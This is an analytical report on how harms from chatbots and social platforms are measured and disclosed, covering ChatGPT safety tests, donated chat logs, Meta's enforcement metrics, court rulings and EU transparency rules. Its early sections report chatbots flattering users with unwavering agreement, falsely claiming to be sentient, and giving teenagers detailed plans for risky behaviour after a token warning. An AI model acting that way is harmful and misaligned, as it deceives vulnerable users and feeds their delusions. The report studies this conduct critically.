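Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of those conversations. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky behaviour but then gave detailed plans for it. A grader who looked only for warnings would have passed many of these replies. The Center may not have used the same prompts and rules in both years, so the fall from 53% to 41% isn't good evidence that ChatGPT became safer.

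The Center for Countering Digital Hate has also tested how OpenAI handles complaints. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful content through the company's European web form. Outsiders can count unanswered complaints themselves, which they can't do with a harm rate.

### Real conversations that users gave away

Researchers can avoid relying on invented users by collecting donated chats. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), researchers led by a team at Stanford University analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and others had appeared in news stories. The researchers defined 28 types of user and chatbot behaviour and used a language model to help label them in the messages. They found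 delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbots falsely claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

The study found that declarations of romantic interest and chatbots' descriptions of themselves as sentient were much more common in longer conversations, so tests made up of short exchanges could easily miss them. It is unclear whether such messages keep people talking or whether people who talk for a long time are more likely to receive them.

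The researchers chose people who had already come to harm, so the 15.5% is not an estimate for users in general. It may not describe the typical participant well either, because the 19 people contributed an average of about 20,600 messages each, and a few who wrote far more than the others could account for most of the total.

Selection can also make a harm look rarer than it is. The team confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, or about 0.02% of all messages. OpenAI's estimate for ordinary ChatGPT traffic was 0.05%. The two figures use different definitions and checks, but it is still striking that the rate was lower among badly harmed users. Participants joined mainly because of delusions, and the chats of anyone who died by suicide could be included only if someone else donated them.

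The Human Line Project, a support group founded in Canada in 2025, has gathered hundreds of accounts of harm from chatbots. People who know about the group and recognise what happened to them are the most likely to contact it, while those who still believe their delusions have no reason to. The accounts can show that a kind of harm exists, possibly before a company has a category for it, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many similar cases went unreported.

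Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety lead, used a single donated transcript to test what OpenAI's tools would have found. It came from Allan Brooks, a Canadian who spent three weeks in May 2025 convinced by ChatGPT that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. OpenAI had already worked with the MIT Media Lab to develop classifiers for emotional behaviour in chats, and had released them publicly. For *Practical Tips for Reducing Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), Adler ran them on a sample of about 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. They flagged more than 85% for unwavering agreement with the user and more than 90% for affirming that the user was unique or special.

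OpenAI helped design both the categories and the detector, so it couldn't easily blame these results on a hostile outsider's definitions. The results suggest that OpenAI had tools that could have flagged this conversation months before it published any rates of distress. But Adler's analysis doesn't show how many ordinary conversations the classifiers would also flag. If ChatGPT agreed with nearly everyone at the time, a score of 85% would indicate a general problem and do little to identify the users in most danger. OpenAI could have settled this by running the same classifiers on a random sample of chats.

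### Counting incidents in the news

Public databases of AI incidents cover many companies. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, mostly from news coverage, and volunteers and editors group those that describe the same event. MIT's AI Incident Tracker then uses Claude to sort the incidents by type of risk and severity of harm. Outsiders define the categories, but the model that applies them comes from a company whose own incidents may appear in the data.

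Favouritism by Claude is probably a smaller problem than uneven reporting. Journalists write more about chatbots when lawsuits or famous cases have made the subject newsworthy, and less once such stories stop being news, so the count can rise or fall while the harm stays constant. Most private harm never reaches a journalist. Each entry counts as one incident whether it affected one person or a million. The databases also don't record how many people used each product without trouble, so a company with ten times as many incidents as its rival may just have ten times as many users.

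### What the testers stand to gain

Outsiders have their own incentives. Common Sense Media says that its institute receives money from philanthropy and industry, "including the makers of some of the technologies we evaluate", but that funders have no control over its published results. Such funding could make an evaluator gentler with its donors or harder on their competitors, although nothing in this severe verdict suggests that the institute was trying to please OpenAI.

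The institute also campaigns. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, calls Common Sense Media an advocacy group, and the group wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. Its rating system is designed so that one severe and reasonably frequent harm can decide the overall rating, however well the product does elsewhere. That may be sensible for parents, but it makes the rating a poor summary of the average reply.

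Still, the institute published a good deal in OpenAI's favor. Fowler (2026), who writes for the institute, reported in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay and more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. The full assessment praises the substance of many crisis replies. The institute also showed OpenAI a draft and printed the company's explanation of the linking delay, which gave readers a reason to doubt one of the main findings.

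The Center for Countering Digital Hate has a more direct interest in reporting a high figure. It says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, and it argues that safeguards must not fail "even once". A group that holds this standard has good reason to look for failures but little reason to estimate how common they are.

News coverage can add to the bias even if each group is careful. Suppose five groups test a chatbot with equally reasonable sets of prompts and find harmful replies 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the time. The average is 30%, but the group that found 50% will probably get the most attention, and the one that found 10% may not publish. Testers could reduce this bias by committing in advance to publish whatever they find.

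## Meta's reports on harmful content

When Steven Adler asked OpenAI to publish regular safety figures, he cited Meta as one of the companies that already do. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has issued its Community Standards Enforcement Report since 2018. The Community Standards are its rules on what people may post, so they serve as its harm taxonomy. Outside experts have reviewed Meta's methods, and an accounting firm has checked some of the figures. But a New Mexico judge ruled in 2026 that the reports don't adequately disclose the risks to young people to the public.

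### Counting views and counting removals

Meta's *Sharing results* explains that the company uses five measures. Two of them, prevalence and the proactive rate, have caused most of the arguments.

Prevalence is the estimated share of views in which people saw content that broke Meta's rules. To estimate it, Meta samples views, and its reviewers label the content in each one. Facebook (2019), as Meta was then called, explained that it counts views because content causes harm by being seen. Because Meta samples views of any content, not just posts its detectors flagged, prevalence can include violations that the detectors missed, but not harmful posts that the rules allow.

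The proactive rate is the share of the content Meta acted on that it found before any user reported it. Meta's *Proactive rate* calls this an indicator of how effectively the company detects violations. However, the denominator includes only content Meta acted on, so a violating post that Meta never acts on does not affect the rate.

Suppose users publish 100,000 posts that break a platform's rules. The company finds and removes 4,850 of them by itself, and removes another 150 after users report them. Its proactive rate is 97% (4,850 / 5,000), but it has removed only 5% of the violating posts. The table shows what happens if the company then changes how it treats user reports.

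| | Found by the company | Removed after a user's report | Left up | Proactive rate | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4,850 | 150 | 95,000 | 97% | 5% |
| Ignores every report | 4,850 | 0 | 95,150 | 100% | 4.85% |
| Acts on many more reports | 4,850 | 5,150 | 90,000 | 48.5% | 10% |

A company that ignores user reports gets a proactive rate of 100%, because it found everything it removed. If it acts on those reports and removes twice as many harmful posts, its rate falls to 50%. A high rate can still be a good sign, since it may mean that fewer people had to see abusive content and report it. But the rate doesn't measure how much harmful content the company missed.

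### The estimates that Frances Haugen disclosed

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave a large collection of internal documents to US financial regulators and journalists. In one from that year, quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, Facebook's own researchers estimated that the company "may action as little as 3-5% of hate" and about 0.6% of violence and incitement. CNN (2021) reported that Facebook missed harmful posts because there was too much content for human reviewers and because algorithms struggled to classify posts whose meaning depended on context.

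The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) contrasted these estimates with testimony to Congress by Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company removed 94% of the hate speech it found. He was probably citing the proactive rate. If so, this summary reverses the figure's meaning, which is that of the hate speech Facebook removed, it had found 94% before anyone reported it. Few people who heard the figure would have guessed that Facebook might be leaving 95% of hate speech online.

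Facebook (2021) replied that people were misconstruing the proactive rate, which covers only content that the company removes. It said it set a high threshold for automatic removal because a lower one would delete more posts by people describing or condemning hate speech they had experienced. It also pointed to the prevalence of hate speech, which it said had fallen by almost 50%. In Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (2021), hate speech accounted for 0.05% of views.

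Prevalence and the removal rate can both be low. Facebook can leave a post up but show it to fewer people, and many hateful posts probably never had much of an audience. Prevalence better reflects what the average user sees, but the removal rate matters more to someone who reports a threat and wants to know whether Facebook will take it down.

The leaked estimates also had different denominators. Gizmodo reported that the 3% to 5% was the share of all hate speech views that came from posts Facebook's automated systems removed. Other documents that Gizmodo quoted seem to count posts. One estimated that Facebook acted on about 2% of hate speech and said it was unlikely to exceed 10% to 20% soon without a major change of strategy. Another said that Facebook was deleting less than 5% of the hate speech people posted, and that even this estimate was optimistic.

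Facebook may remove some posts before many people see them, so a share of views can be very different from a share of posts. If removed posts averaged 10 views and the others averaged 100, a company that removed 5% of the views would have removed about a third of the posts. *Facebook Hides Its Hate Speech Problem* used the leaked estimate to calculate that Facebook had probably left up around 250 million pieces of hate speech in its Groups, after removing 12 million. That calculation holds only if the estimate is a share of posts and applies equally to Groups. But the documents that count posts also put the removal rate below 10%, so it was probably very low on either measure.

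Critics disagreed about whether Facebook had lied. Rochefort and Rogoff, writing for the campaign group Ranking Digital Rights, said the documents proved that it had repeatedly misled or lied to the public. *Facebook Hides Its Hate Speech Problem* was just as critical of the company, but argued that Haugen's lawyers were wrong to call its statements false. The second view is more convincing on the proactive rate, which can be accurate and still give readers the wrong idea. The more serious charge is that Facebook had estimates of its removal rate but published a far more flattering figure, much like Milgrom's salesman, who reports only his most favourable data.

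### What teenagers reported in a survey

Another internal study, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, instead asked Instagram users around the world about their unpleasant experiences, including any in the previous seven days. Instagram's well-being team ran the survey. Arturo Béjar, who from 2009 to 2015 had led the Facebook engineering team responsible for protecting users, returned as a consultant to the well-being team from 2019 to 2021.

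According to *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), 26% of users under 16 recalled having a bad experience in the past week because they saw hostility towards someone based on race, religion or identity. More than a fifth had felt worse about themselves after looking at other people's posts, and 13% had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Screenagers, a film project about children and technology, reports that almost 20% of 13- to 15-year-olds had seen unwanted nudity or sexual material.

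The first results were higher, and Meta revised them down after a reassessment. A spokesman, Andy Stone, also pointed out that the survey did not precisely define an unwanted advance. Two teenagers who received the same message could therefore give different answers. But a stricter definition would not entirely solve this, since only the teenager knows whether the message was unwanted.

These figures are much higher than Meta's published rates, but the survey measures a share of people over a week, while Meta's prevalence measures a share of views. In Meta's *Q3 One Pager* (2022), bullying and harassment made up 0.04% to 0.05% of views on Instagram. If 0.045% of views show bullying, a teenager who looks at 1,500 posts a week will see an average of about 0.7 bullying posts in that time. If these posts are spread randomly among users, about half of such teenagers will see at least one each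 week.

Changing the denominator is therefore enough to turn 0.045% into nearly 50%. The 0.05% and 26% figures don't contradict each other, and they cover different behaviour, so comparing them doesn't show that Meta missed most of the abuse.

Prevalence doesn't show how unevenly people experience abuse. In the same example, if the harmful posts reached only one teenager in fifty, each would see about 34 a week and the rest none, but prevalence would still be 0.045%. A survey could show the difference, particularly if it included questions about how often something had happened.

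The survey also covered experiences that have little to do with Meta's rules. A holiday photo can make someone feel worse about their own life without breaking a rule. A stranger's first message may feel threatening to a 14-year-old even if it looks harmless to a reviewer. Many sexual advances presumably arrive in private messages, which a sample of post views would not include.

Surveys also have errors, because people misremember when things happened and those who had a bad experience may be more willing to answer. A survey rate is also a poor guide to what a company should remove, because posts that people have every right to publish can still upset other users.

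Béjar believed Meta had neglected the survey's findings. He said managers who had built their careers on small improvements in prevalence were not receptive to the idea that this approach wasn't working. In November 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta had repeatedly failed to take fairly simple steps to protect users, especially teenagers, according to the introduction to his *How To Reduce the Sexual Solicitation of Teens on Instagram*. Meta denied rejecting the team's approach. In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens*, Stone called it "absurd" to suggest a conflict between surveys and prevalence, and said the company acted on both.

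A company can use both measures, as Stone said. But Meta published its prevalence figures regularly, while the public learned of these survey results through Béjar. Publishing both would have shown that more than one in eight young teenagers can receive an unwanted sexual advance in a week on a platform where very few views are of content that breaks the rules.

A repeated survey could also test some of Meta's later claims. In 2024 the company introduced Teen Accounts, which gave younger Instagram users stricter default settings. When outside researchers criticised these protections, Meta told TIME that teenagers in the accounts were seeing less sensitive content and getting less unwanted contact. Asking teenagers the 2021 questions again would help show how much their experience had changed.

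### What the outside reviewers checked

Before the Haugen disclosures, Facebook had invited outside experts, the Data Transparency Advisory Group, to examine its measurements. The group reviewed prevalence, the proactive rate and the amount of content Facebook acted on. According to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), the group found all three to be reasonable ways of measuring violations and thought the company's method for auditing the accuracy of its reviews was well designed, "if executed as described".

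The group judged the design of the audits, and its approval depended on Facebook carrying them out as designed. It also assessed how well Facebook measured violations of its rules, but not whether those rules covered the right harms. The closest it came to that question, according to Facebook's summary, was to recommend giving users more ways to contribute to the policies.

Meta later hired the accounting firm EY to examine its figures for October to December 2021. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes EY's opinion, dated 6 May 2022, that the metrics were "fairly stated, in all material respects" based on specified criteria. In the accompanying statement, Meta's management begins with the Community Standards, which it says define what Facebook and Instagram allow.

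EY's opinion is good evidence that Meta didn't invent or miscalculate the figures for that quarter. Readers can't learn from it whether the criteria captured what users found harmful. EY could also have found the proactive rate accurate without considering whether it gave readers a sensible idea of how much harm Meta missed.

The reviews made it harder to accuse Meta of fabricating its figures, but Meta kept control over the categories. Large platforms now also have reporting and audit duties under European law.

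### New rules in January 2025

Meta used this control in January 2025, when it relaxed some of its rules, including those on hateful conduct, and cut back automated enforcement against less serious violations. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, Meta described the aim as allowing more speech while making fewer mistakes.

A change in the rules can change prevalence even if users see the same posts. Suppose reviewers label 10,000 views and find 8 violations, 3 of which are insults that the new rules permit. Prevalence will drop from 0.08% to 0.05%. If people then post more of these insults and views of them rise from 3 to 9, prevalence will stay at 0.05%, although it would have been 0.14% under the old rules. A steady figure after a rule change therefore doesn't show that users' experience stayed the same.

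Meta mostly emphasized mistakes, meaning content it removed but should have left up. It said that by the second quarter of 2025 it had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75%. This may have benefited people whose posts it had been removing wrongly, but a company can also reduce its mistakes by removing less. If it removes 100,000 posts and 10% of these removals are wrong, it makes 10,000 mistakes. If it cuts its removals to 25,000 and is still wrong 10% of the time, it makes 2,500 mistakes, a 75% reduction with no improvement in accuracy.

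Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, its first report after the change, promised figures on the company's mistakes. Meta has since added "enforcement precision", the share of its removals that were correct. This averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. Roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was therefore wrong, a rate that Meta's earlier reports did not give. Precision does not account for violations that the company missed.

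The changes in the other figures are difficult to interpret. Social Media Today reported a 7% reduction in proactive detection of hateful conduct in early 2025, and suggested that Meta's systems had become less sensitive to it. That is plausible after a cut in automated enforcement, but the table above shows that a proactive rate can also fall because a company acts on more user reports.

In a later quarter, the prevalence of nudity and violent content rose on both platforms, and bullying rose on Facebook. Meta said in a statement quoted by Social Media Today that this was "largely due to" better reviewer training and workflow changes, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. If so, users may not have seen more harmful content than before. But if better-trained reviewers find more violations, the earlier figures were probably too low, even under Meta's own rules.

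By the first half of 2026, Meta was describing prevalence as consistent. It had moved from quarterly to twice-yearly reports, though it still breaks the data down by quarter. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* that it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The choice of model could easily change Meta's figures, since language models differed widely when Pinterest's researchers compared them with a human reviewer.

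Meta discloses many of its changes in method. For example, Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* explains that in 2022 the company changed how it counts appeals to include people who told it they disagreed with a decision. Notes like this show that two figures aren't comparable, but they don't help much with estimating what the old method would have found.

### How New Mexico's courts treated the reports

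New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, accusing it of making false public statements, Tech Policy Press reported. According to PBS News, the state also accused Meta of hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about the platforms' effects on children's mental health. In March 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. The jury counted 37,500 violations on each of two claims and imposed the maximum fine of $5,000 per violation, a total of $375 million, MLex reported. Meta said it worked hard to keep people safe, had been clear about how difficult this was, and would appeal.

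A judge then held a second trial on whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ruled in August that they were. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he found the enforcement reports "insufficient" to disclose the risks to young users or to correct Meta's misrepresentations about its platforms. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million for prevention and treatment.

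One of his reasons was that hardly anyone would come across the reports. Meta's home page had no direct link to the section of its website containing them, and Facebook and Instagram did not show them to people who signed up. In the app, users had to go through several menus to reach them.

The judge also relied on Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, who testified that the reports assess Meta's "compliance with its own ability to detect problems" rather than how common the problems are. This is a fair description of the proactive rate but less so of prevalence, which can include violations that Meta's detectors missed. Lubin was right, however, that teenagers couldn't learn from the reports how often people like them encountered suicide, eating disorders or sexual exploitation on the platforms. Prevalence is a share of all views, so it doesn't show a teenager's risk, and it counts only views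 of content that breaks Meta's own rules.

The trial also made public some of Meta's internal presentations. In one from August 2022, the company estimated that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week behaved in ways associated with "problematic use". Prevalence figures for content don't measure this, because someone can lose sleep scrolling through posts that all follow the rules. In another, from June 2023, Meta acknowledged that teenagers had worse "integrity experiences" than adults, so an average across all users probably understates how much harmful content teenagers see.

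These compulsory disclosures look worse for Meta than its published reports do. But comparing the two is an imperfect test of whether the reports left out bad news, because they measure different things and the state's lawyers had a strong incentive to select the most damaging material.

The judge's orders would change who sees Meta's figures more than how Meta produces them. Facebook and Instagram must show a banner to teenagers in New Mexico at least once a week and to adults there at least once a month. One of the banner's links leads to the section of Meta's website where the company publishes the reports. The reports will still give prevalence by views under Meta's own definitions.

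Another order requires Meta to report its detection rate for new child sexual abuse material and to improve that rate by at least 5% over five years. The order does not specify how Meta should estimate the material it fails to detect. Suppose Meta finds 6,000 new images and estimates that it missed 4,000, for a detection rate of 60%. If the required improvement is relative, the target is 63%. Meta could reach it by finding 300 more of the 10,000 images, or by finding no more and lowering its estimate of the missed images to about 3,500.

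The state had asked for an independent monitor, who might have caught this kind of change. The judge refused, saying that the proposal was vague and would let the monitor choose which harms to test for and what level was acceptable. He compared Meta to a polluting factory, where a monitor would normally measure known pollutants against a set limit. His worry about giving one outsider so much power is reasonable, but his refusal leaves Meta to choose how it measures, with the state checking afterwards whether it has complied.

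Meta must keep its Content Library, a tool for studying public posts. University research oversight boards will decide which researchers and projects qualify to use it, and Meta will have no say. Researchers could then apply their own harm categories to the posts, but public posts won't show how many teenagers receive sexual advances in private messages.

In September 2026, a jury in a separate New Mexico case considered what Facebook and its executives had told the public about privacy and about the company's policies on hate speech, violence and misinformation. Hendrix (2026), in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*, reported that the jury found 26 of 29 statements willfully deceptive. The jury counted almost 43.9 million violations by multiplying the statements by estimates of how many New Mexicans each could have reached. At $5,000 per violation, Meta could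 have owed $219 billion (Hendricks, *Potential $219 billion penalty*, 2026).

ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reported that a judge set the penalty in October at about $570 per violation. The sum was unusual, as PBS News noted in *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026). Meta disagreed with the jury's verdict and said it had a First Amendment right to manage its platforms as it thought best. The verdict shows that a company can be liable for what it tells the public about how it handles harmful content, but a finding that executives misled people does not mean that Meta miscalculated a prevalence figure.

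WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* counted 29 other states suing Meta in a joint federal case over young people's mental health and eight suing in their own state courts. Most state attorneys general, but not New Mexico's, then joined a $17 billion child safety settlement in August 2026. Settlements usually end a case before a judge rules on the evidence, so New Mexico's August judgment may remain the most detailed court finding on Meta's enforcement reports for some time. The judgment's five-year supervision period will pause during any appeal if Meta posts a bond.

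## Europe's rules for platform reports, audits and data access

The New Mexico judge left Meta to decide how it measures harm, but the European Union's Digital Services Act takes some of these decisions away from large platforms. EU officials write the report template and its categories, outside auditors check each company every year, and researchers can apply for internal data. The companies still find, label and count the harmful content themselves.

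The strictest rules cover services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include illegal content and harm to minors or to people's mental well-being (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

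### Error rates that platforms have to publish

Platforms must report how much content they remove and, according to the European Commission, the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must give accuracy figures for each official EU language. OpenAI withheld its detector's error rates when it published its estimates of users in distress, which a platform can't lawfully do under these rules.

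Platforms used to report in different formats and categories. A common template took effect in July 2025, and the first reports to use it, covering the second half of that year, were due by the end of February 2026. The Commission said in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) that people could now easily compare the number of moderation decisions across platforms in areas such as scams and the protection of minors.

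*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports from eight social media platforms. The template includes accuracy (the share of all items a system judges correctly), precision and recall (sensitivity). The platforms supplied the first three columns of figures below.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test sample |
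|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | Roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | Roughly 74% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145%, which is impossible |

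The last column assumes that each platform calculated its three figures from a single sample. A system's errors are the violations it misses plus its false alarms, and together they must equal 1 − accuracy. Solving for the share of violations gives:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

The results suggest the platforms tested their systems on very different material. If 96% of TikTok's sample broke the rules, the sample probably consisted mostly of videos that its systems or users had already flagged. A test like that can't count harmful videos that nobody noticed, so TikTok's recall of 93.8% doesn't show that it catches more than Facebook, which reported 52%. Facebook's sample seems much closer to ordinary content, and its lower recall may come from a harder test. Snapchat must have used more than one sample, averaged its results, or defined the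 terms differently.

When violations are rare, a system can be highly accurate and still miss almost all of them. YouTube's system apparently caught about one violation in 670, yet it was right 98.92% of the time, almost exactly what a system that never flagged anything would have scored. But the recall figure, about 0.15%, is hard to believe. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative in those six months. If those were only 0.15% of all violations, there would have been about 20 billion violations. The figure seems more likely to reflect an unusual definition or a mistake.

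The template requires platforms to publish error rates but evidently lets them choose the sample. It also lets them measure errors against their own rules, which may not cover some harms.

Platforms struggled with even the simpler requirements. Only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X broke their figures down by language, and X covered only 7 of the EU's 24 official languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest provided neither breakdown. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of its content.

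Platforms also count their own users, so they control a number that others could use to calculate rates of harm. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Its owner, Google, said that privacy limits on tracking people across devices could lead to overcounting, although the figures were for signed-in users. A rate of harm per Dutch user based on this figure would probably be much too low.

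### A public database of moderation decisions

When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must give the user its reasons and send a copy, without personal data, to the EU's public Transparency Database. The platform must state in each entry what it did, why, and whether it used automation (*Automated Transparency*, 2024). The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied sent about 630 million entries in the second half of 2025.

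Platforms can't choose to disclose only the decisions that look good, and anyone can count the entries in the database without waiting for a company's report. But a harmful post that a platform leaves up produces no entry. The database also leaves out the posts themselves, so outsiders can't check whether a platform labelled them correctly.

The number of entries is a poor guide to how much harm a platform contains. Pinterest sent about two entries per monthly user, almost 600 times X's rate, but it is implausible that Pinterest is 600 times as dangerous.

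EU officials chose the database's categories, but platforms decide which category each post belongs in. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an early audit, found that the most common category on YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn, TikTok and Instagram was "scope of platform service", which means only that the content didn't belong on the platform. Platforms could add a second category, but only Pinterest and X did, in fewer than 0.04% of their entries. X described all its decisions as concerning illegal content.

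A platform might prefer a vague category because it reveals less, but the categories themselves may also cause some of the vagueness. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared them with platforms' own terms and conditions and found that the two seem to cover partly different subjects. Some categories also overlap, so a reviewer may have several reasonable options for the same rule. The study looked at how well the categories fit platforms' written rules, not at how platforms enforce them, so it can't show how much of the vagueness comes from the categories and how much from the companies. Some of its results also depend on a language model whose annotations agreed only modestly with those of the study's one human annotator.

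Since the template and the database now share categories, researchers can check one against the other. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two sources' counts of actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. These counts should match.

| Platform | Actions in the platform's report | Actions in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
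| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 168.6 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |

YouTube reported more than 170 times as many actions as it entered in the database, though its two totals for advertisements nearly matched. X submitted about 218,000 entries of other kinds and labelled almost all of them "synthetic media". X said its staff handled nearly every case without automation on the day the post appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Platforms are supposed to submit entries "without undue delay", but the median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 for X.

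The errors don't consistently make moderation look more active or less active. Snapchat's report listed only 2,961 decisions prompted by reports of illegal content, while the database listed almost 1.8 million. X had the worst database entries of the eight platforms but one of the best reports. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the reports and the database entries. The errors look more like disorder than a plan to hide harm, although disorder would also help a company that wanted to hide something.

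Outsiders could find these mismatches only because the rules require two accounts of the same decisions. On 2 December, the Commission discussed the mismatches with platforms and national regulators at a *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

Users can also ask independent bodies to review a platform's decision. These bodies overturned 52% of the decisions in the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so this figure isn't an error rate for moderation in general, and Meta's claim that about 91% of its removals are correct could still be true.

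### Yearly audits

Under Article 37 of the Act, the largest services must pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors, unlike ordinary readers, can compare a company's published figures with its internal records. The accounting firm KPMG, which also advises on compliance with the Act, reviewed 23 audit reports from 2025 in *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). It notes that auditors found some companies' published reports differed from their source data, and some lacked the required accuracy and error rates. Auditors also found decisions missing from the Transparency Database.

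Auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion, so paying for an audit doesn't guarantee a favorable opinion. Only 6% of opinions on individual duties were negative, but failing a single duty can apparently be enough to make the overall opinion negative. If a service had 50 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one independently, it would fail at least one about 95% of the time.

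The overall opinions are also hard to compare. X's auditor gave no negative opinions on individual duties, but it gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many open investigations into X. Facebook and Instagram also faced many investigations, and their auditors gave no overall opinion for that reason. Some auditors tested a company's internal controls, others tested the results directly, and some didn't consistently say which they had done.

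The auditors also often lacked a clear standard. The Act requires platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't say, for example, how much hate speech is too much. KPMG links the many qualified opinions in this area to the law's "broad and subjective interpretation" and sees a need for more guidance. Auditors mostly asked for better documentation, so a platform could satisfy them by recording its reasoning more carefully, even if its users saw just as much harmful content.

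Critics have made a similar point about the whole system. At a workshop reported by Verfassungsblog (2025), 30 lawyers, researchers, campaigners and regulators concluded that large platforms prioritize the ceremonial side of reporting. Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the risk assessments and audits don't address whether companies keep users safe.

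Clearer standards may help. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies now compare their measures with them. In its 2026 risk assessment, Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found that Pornhub had failed to comply with its duty to protect minors. FTI had reached the same conclusion a year earlier, so the guidelines don't fully explain the finding.

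A company still writes the risk assessment that its auditor examines, and chooses which figures to include. TikTok, for example, reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. Scott and Jahangir note that it was unclear whether this was all the AI-generated video on the platform. TikTok would have labelled almost all such videos if there were 80 million, but fewer than one in ten if there were 800 million.

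Audits can also reveal the least about the companies that most worry regulators. Auditors declined to reach conclusions on how several social media platforms handled risks, minors and researchers' access to data because the Commission was already investigating those subjects.

### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms, which the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán describes in its guide *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). They can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts anyone can see. For internal data, they must first convince a national regulator that they and their project meet the Act's conditions, and the regulator then sends the request to the platform. This second route opened in late October 2025, when the detailed rules (the "delegated act") took effect.

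Data access for vetted researchers could weaken a company's control over how harms are defined, detected and reported more than anything else in the Act. Researchers could define a harm themselves, apply their own detector to the platform's data and publish the result. They could also ask for records of how the platform's detectors had performed.

Applicants first need to know what data exists. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German research institute that advises applicants. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these underdeveloped and highly superficial. Applicants must also show that they are free of commercial interests, will protect the data and can't get it any other way. To study several platforms, they must apply separately for each.

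The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the official portal opened. On 19 February 2026, the team learned that its application had failed on five of seven counts. The European Commission (2026) reported that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May.

According to Weller's talk, regulators had approved no applications for vetted access as of mid-September 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI-written search summaries. They may have meant only that it had applied. Even if they were right, regulators had approved very few applications after almost a year.

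Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications for public data, while TikTok approved about three quarters. These rates don't show how useful the data was, and the two platforms may have received applications of different quality.

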